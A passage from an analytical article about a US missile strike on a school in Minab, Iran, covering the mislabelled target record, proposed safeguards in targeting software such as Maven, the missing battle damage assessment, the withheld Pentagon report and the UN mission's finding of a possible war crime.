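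UN investigators concluded that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This finding complicates all these explanations. The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation don't mention it in the published accounts. If it is right, someone was thinking about this particular site shortly before the attack, and it was more than an old entry included with a thousand others. The false label could still have mattered, because a report that a commander was in a naval building is much more believable than a report that he was in a primary school.

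### The change most likely to have prevented it

The obvious fix is to connect notes like the one from 2019 to the target database. That link would have given later reviewers a reason to look at the site again. The military should add it, even though it would protect only sites where an analyst had already noticed something. Reviewers who had several chances to see the playground might also have ignored the note.

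The change most likely to have saved the school is a software block that keeps any building with expired intelligence off the strike list until a named person has looked at a current picture and recorded what the building is now used for. The block works even if nobody has noticed a change, and it would have stopped a hurried commander from clicking past an existing rule. The reviewer needs to record the building's use because someone asked only to confirm that the building is still there will say yes, as will someone asked whether it matches the old picture, if that picture is recent enough to include the pitch.

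At half an hour per target, 20 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in about three working days, and the administration had weeks. Commanders could also have left the unchecked buildings for a later day, although that would have weakened the opening blow they wanted. A force may need an exception for a missile launcher that is about to fire, but a building that has stood in the same place for more than a decade rarely justifies one. Any commander who overrides the block on unchecked targets should have to sign for the decision.

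More reviewers would have helped less if they had no separate evidence, because people working from the same false record may all miss the same school.

Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that the Minab record was not the only bad one. The Decoder describes a similar idea from targeting experts, which is to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps. Both are good uses of AI, because a computer can search just as thoroughly for every target. But staff now have more reason to expect Maven to catch errors, so they may check less themselves. Nobody has published how many bad targets the new function misses, and until someone does, the lack of a flag shouldn't count as an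 up-to-date check of the target.

### What the military did with the evidence

A force that hits the wrong target can still find out why and warn the people planning the next attack. The normal procedure is a three-stage battle damage assessment. Analysts first establish what the weapon hit and how much damage it did. They then assess whether the target can still function. In the third stage, usually led by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), they review all the relevant pictures and other intelligence to judge what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

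The first two stages are poorly suited to finding a mistaken label because they assess whether a strike destroyed the intended building. By that measure, the two-missile strike on the school succeeded. Analysts finished both stages within a week, and Cohen reports that the results indicated American responsibility. But as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage. His sources called that unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

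A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed a body independent of any agency that might have played a part in the strike. This argument has some force, because the DIA oversees both MIDB and MARS and would have been examining a failure in its own database. One of Cohen's sources replied that the third stage and the investigation could have run side by side, with the DIA's findings serving as evidence that the investigators were free to question.

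Cohen's sources suspect a political motive. In 2025 a third-stage assessment by the DIA contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source said leaders didn't want a repeat. The timing is consistent with that motive, but the public evidence can't confirm it.

The secrecy is harder to defend than the missing assessment. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, and Central Command then gave only a handful of officers access, although the war was still going on. Commanders planning the next day's attacks needed to know that some old records described schools as bases and that people had been overriding the alerts, even if they didn't need the names of those at fault. The military could have sent that warning within days without prejudging anyone's guilt, since officials already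 knew by then how the mistake had happened, according to one of CNN's sources.

The investigating officer submitted a report in April. Central Command kept it because, the US official said, the failures went back years and needed further examination. In June, RSN's *Pentagon* reported that the findings might be classified. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff that the report would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still under way. No public version had appeared by early December.

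A draft House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days "after completion", so the deadline would never arrive if the Pentagon never declared the investigation complete. A fixed date would work better. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of the report, along with those on other civilian-harm cases.

The most detailed official judgment so far therefore comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. On 17 September it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. It found that the United States had gone beyond negligence because it attacked the building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". A White House spokesperson responded that the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had been "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and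 the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so it seems unlikely to be biased in Tehran's favor.

Their report isn't legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires. It also draws partly on press reports about the Pentagon's own inquiry, so it doesn't independently confirm everything in them. The finding of recklessness depends on what particular people knew. A commander who dismissed a general alert about old data knew that some targets might be wrong, but one who had seen the analyst's note knew something much worse. The Pentagon probably has the records that would settle what they knew, and releasing them could strengthen or weaken the accusation.

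In May, Cooper told senators that Central Command had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. The Intercept (2026) disputes that Minab was the only such case and quotes an official who expects hundreds of cases from Iran. In October, the command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm with technical experts and foreign allies. When The Intercept reported in August, the command's civilian-harm team still had only one person, who had not yet finished the cases from Yemen.
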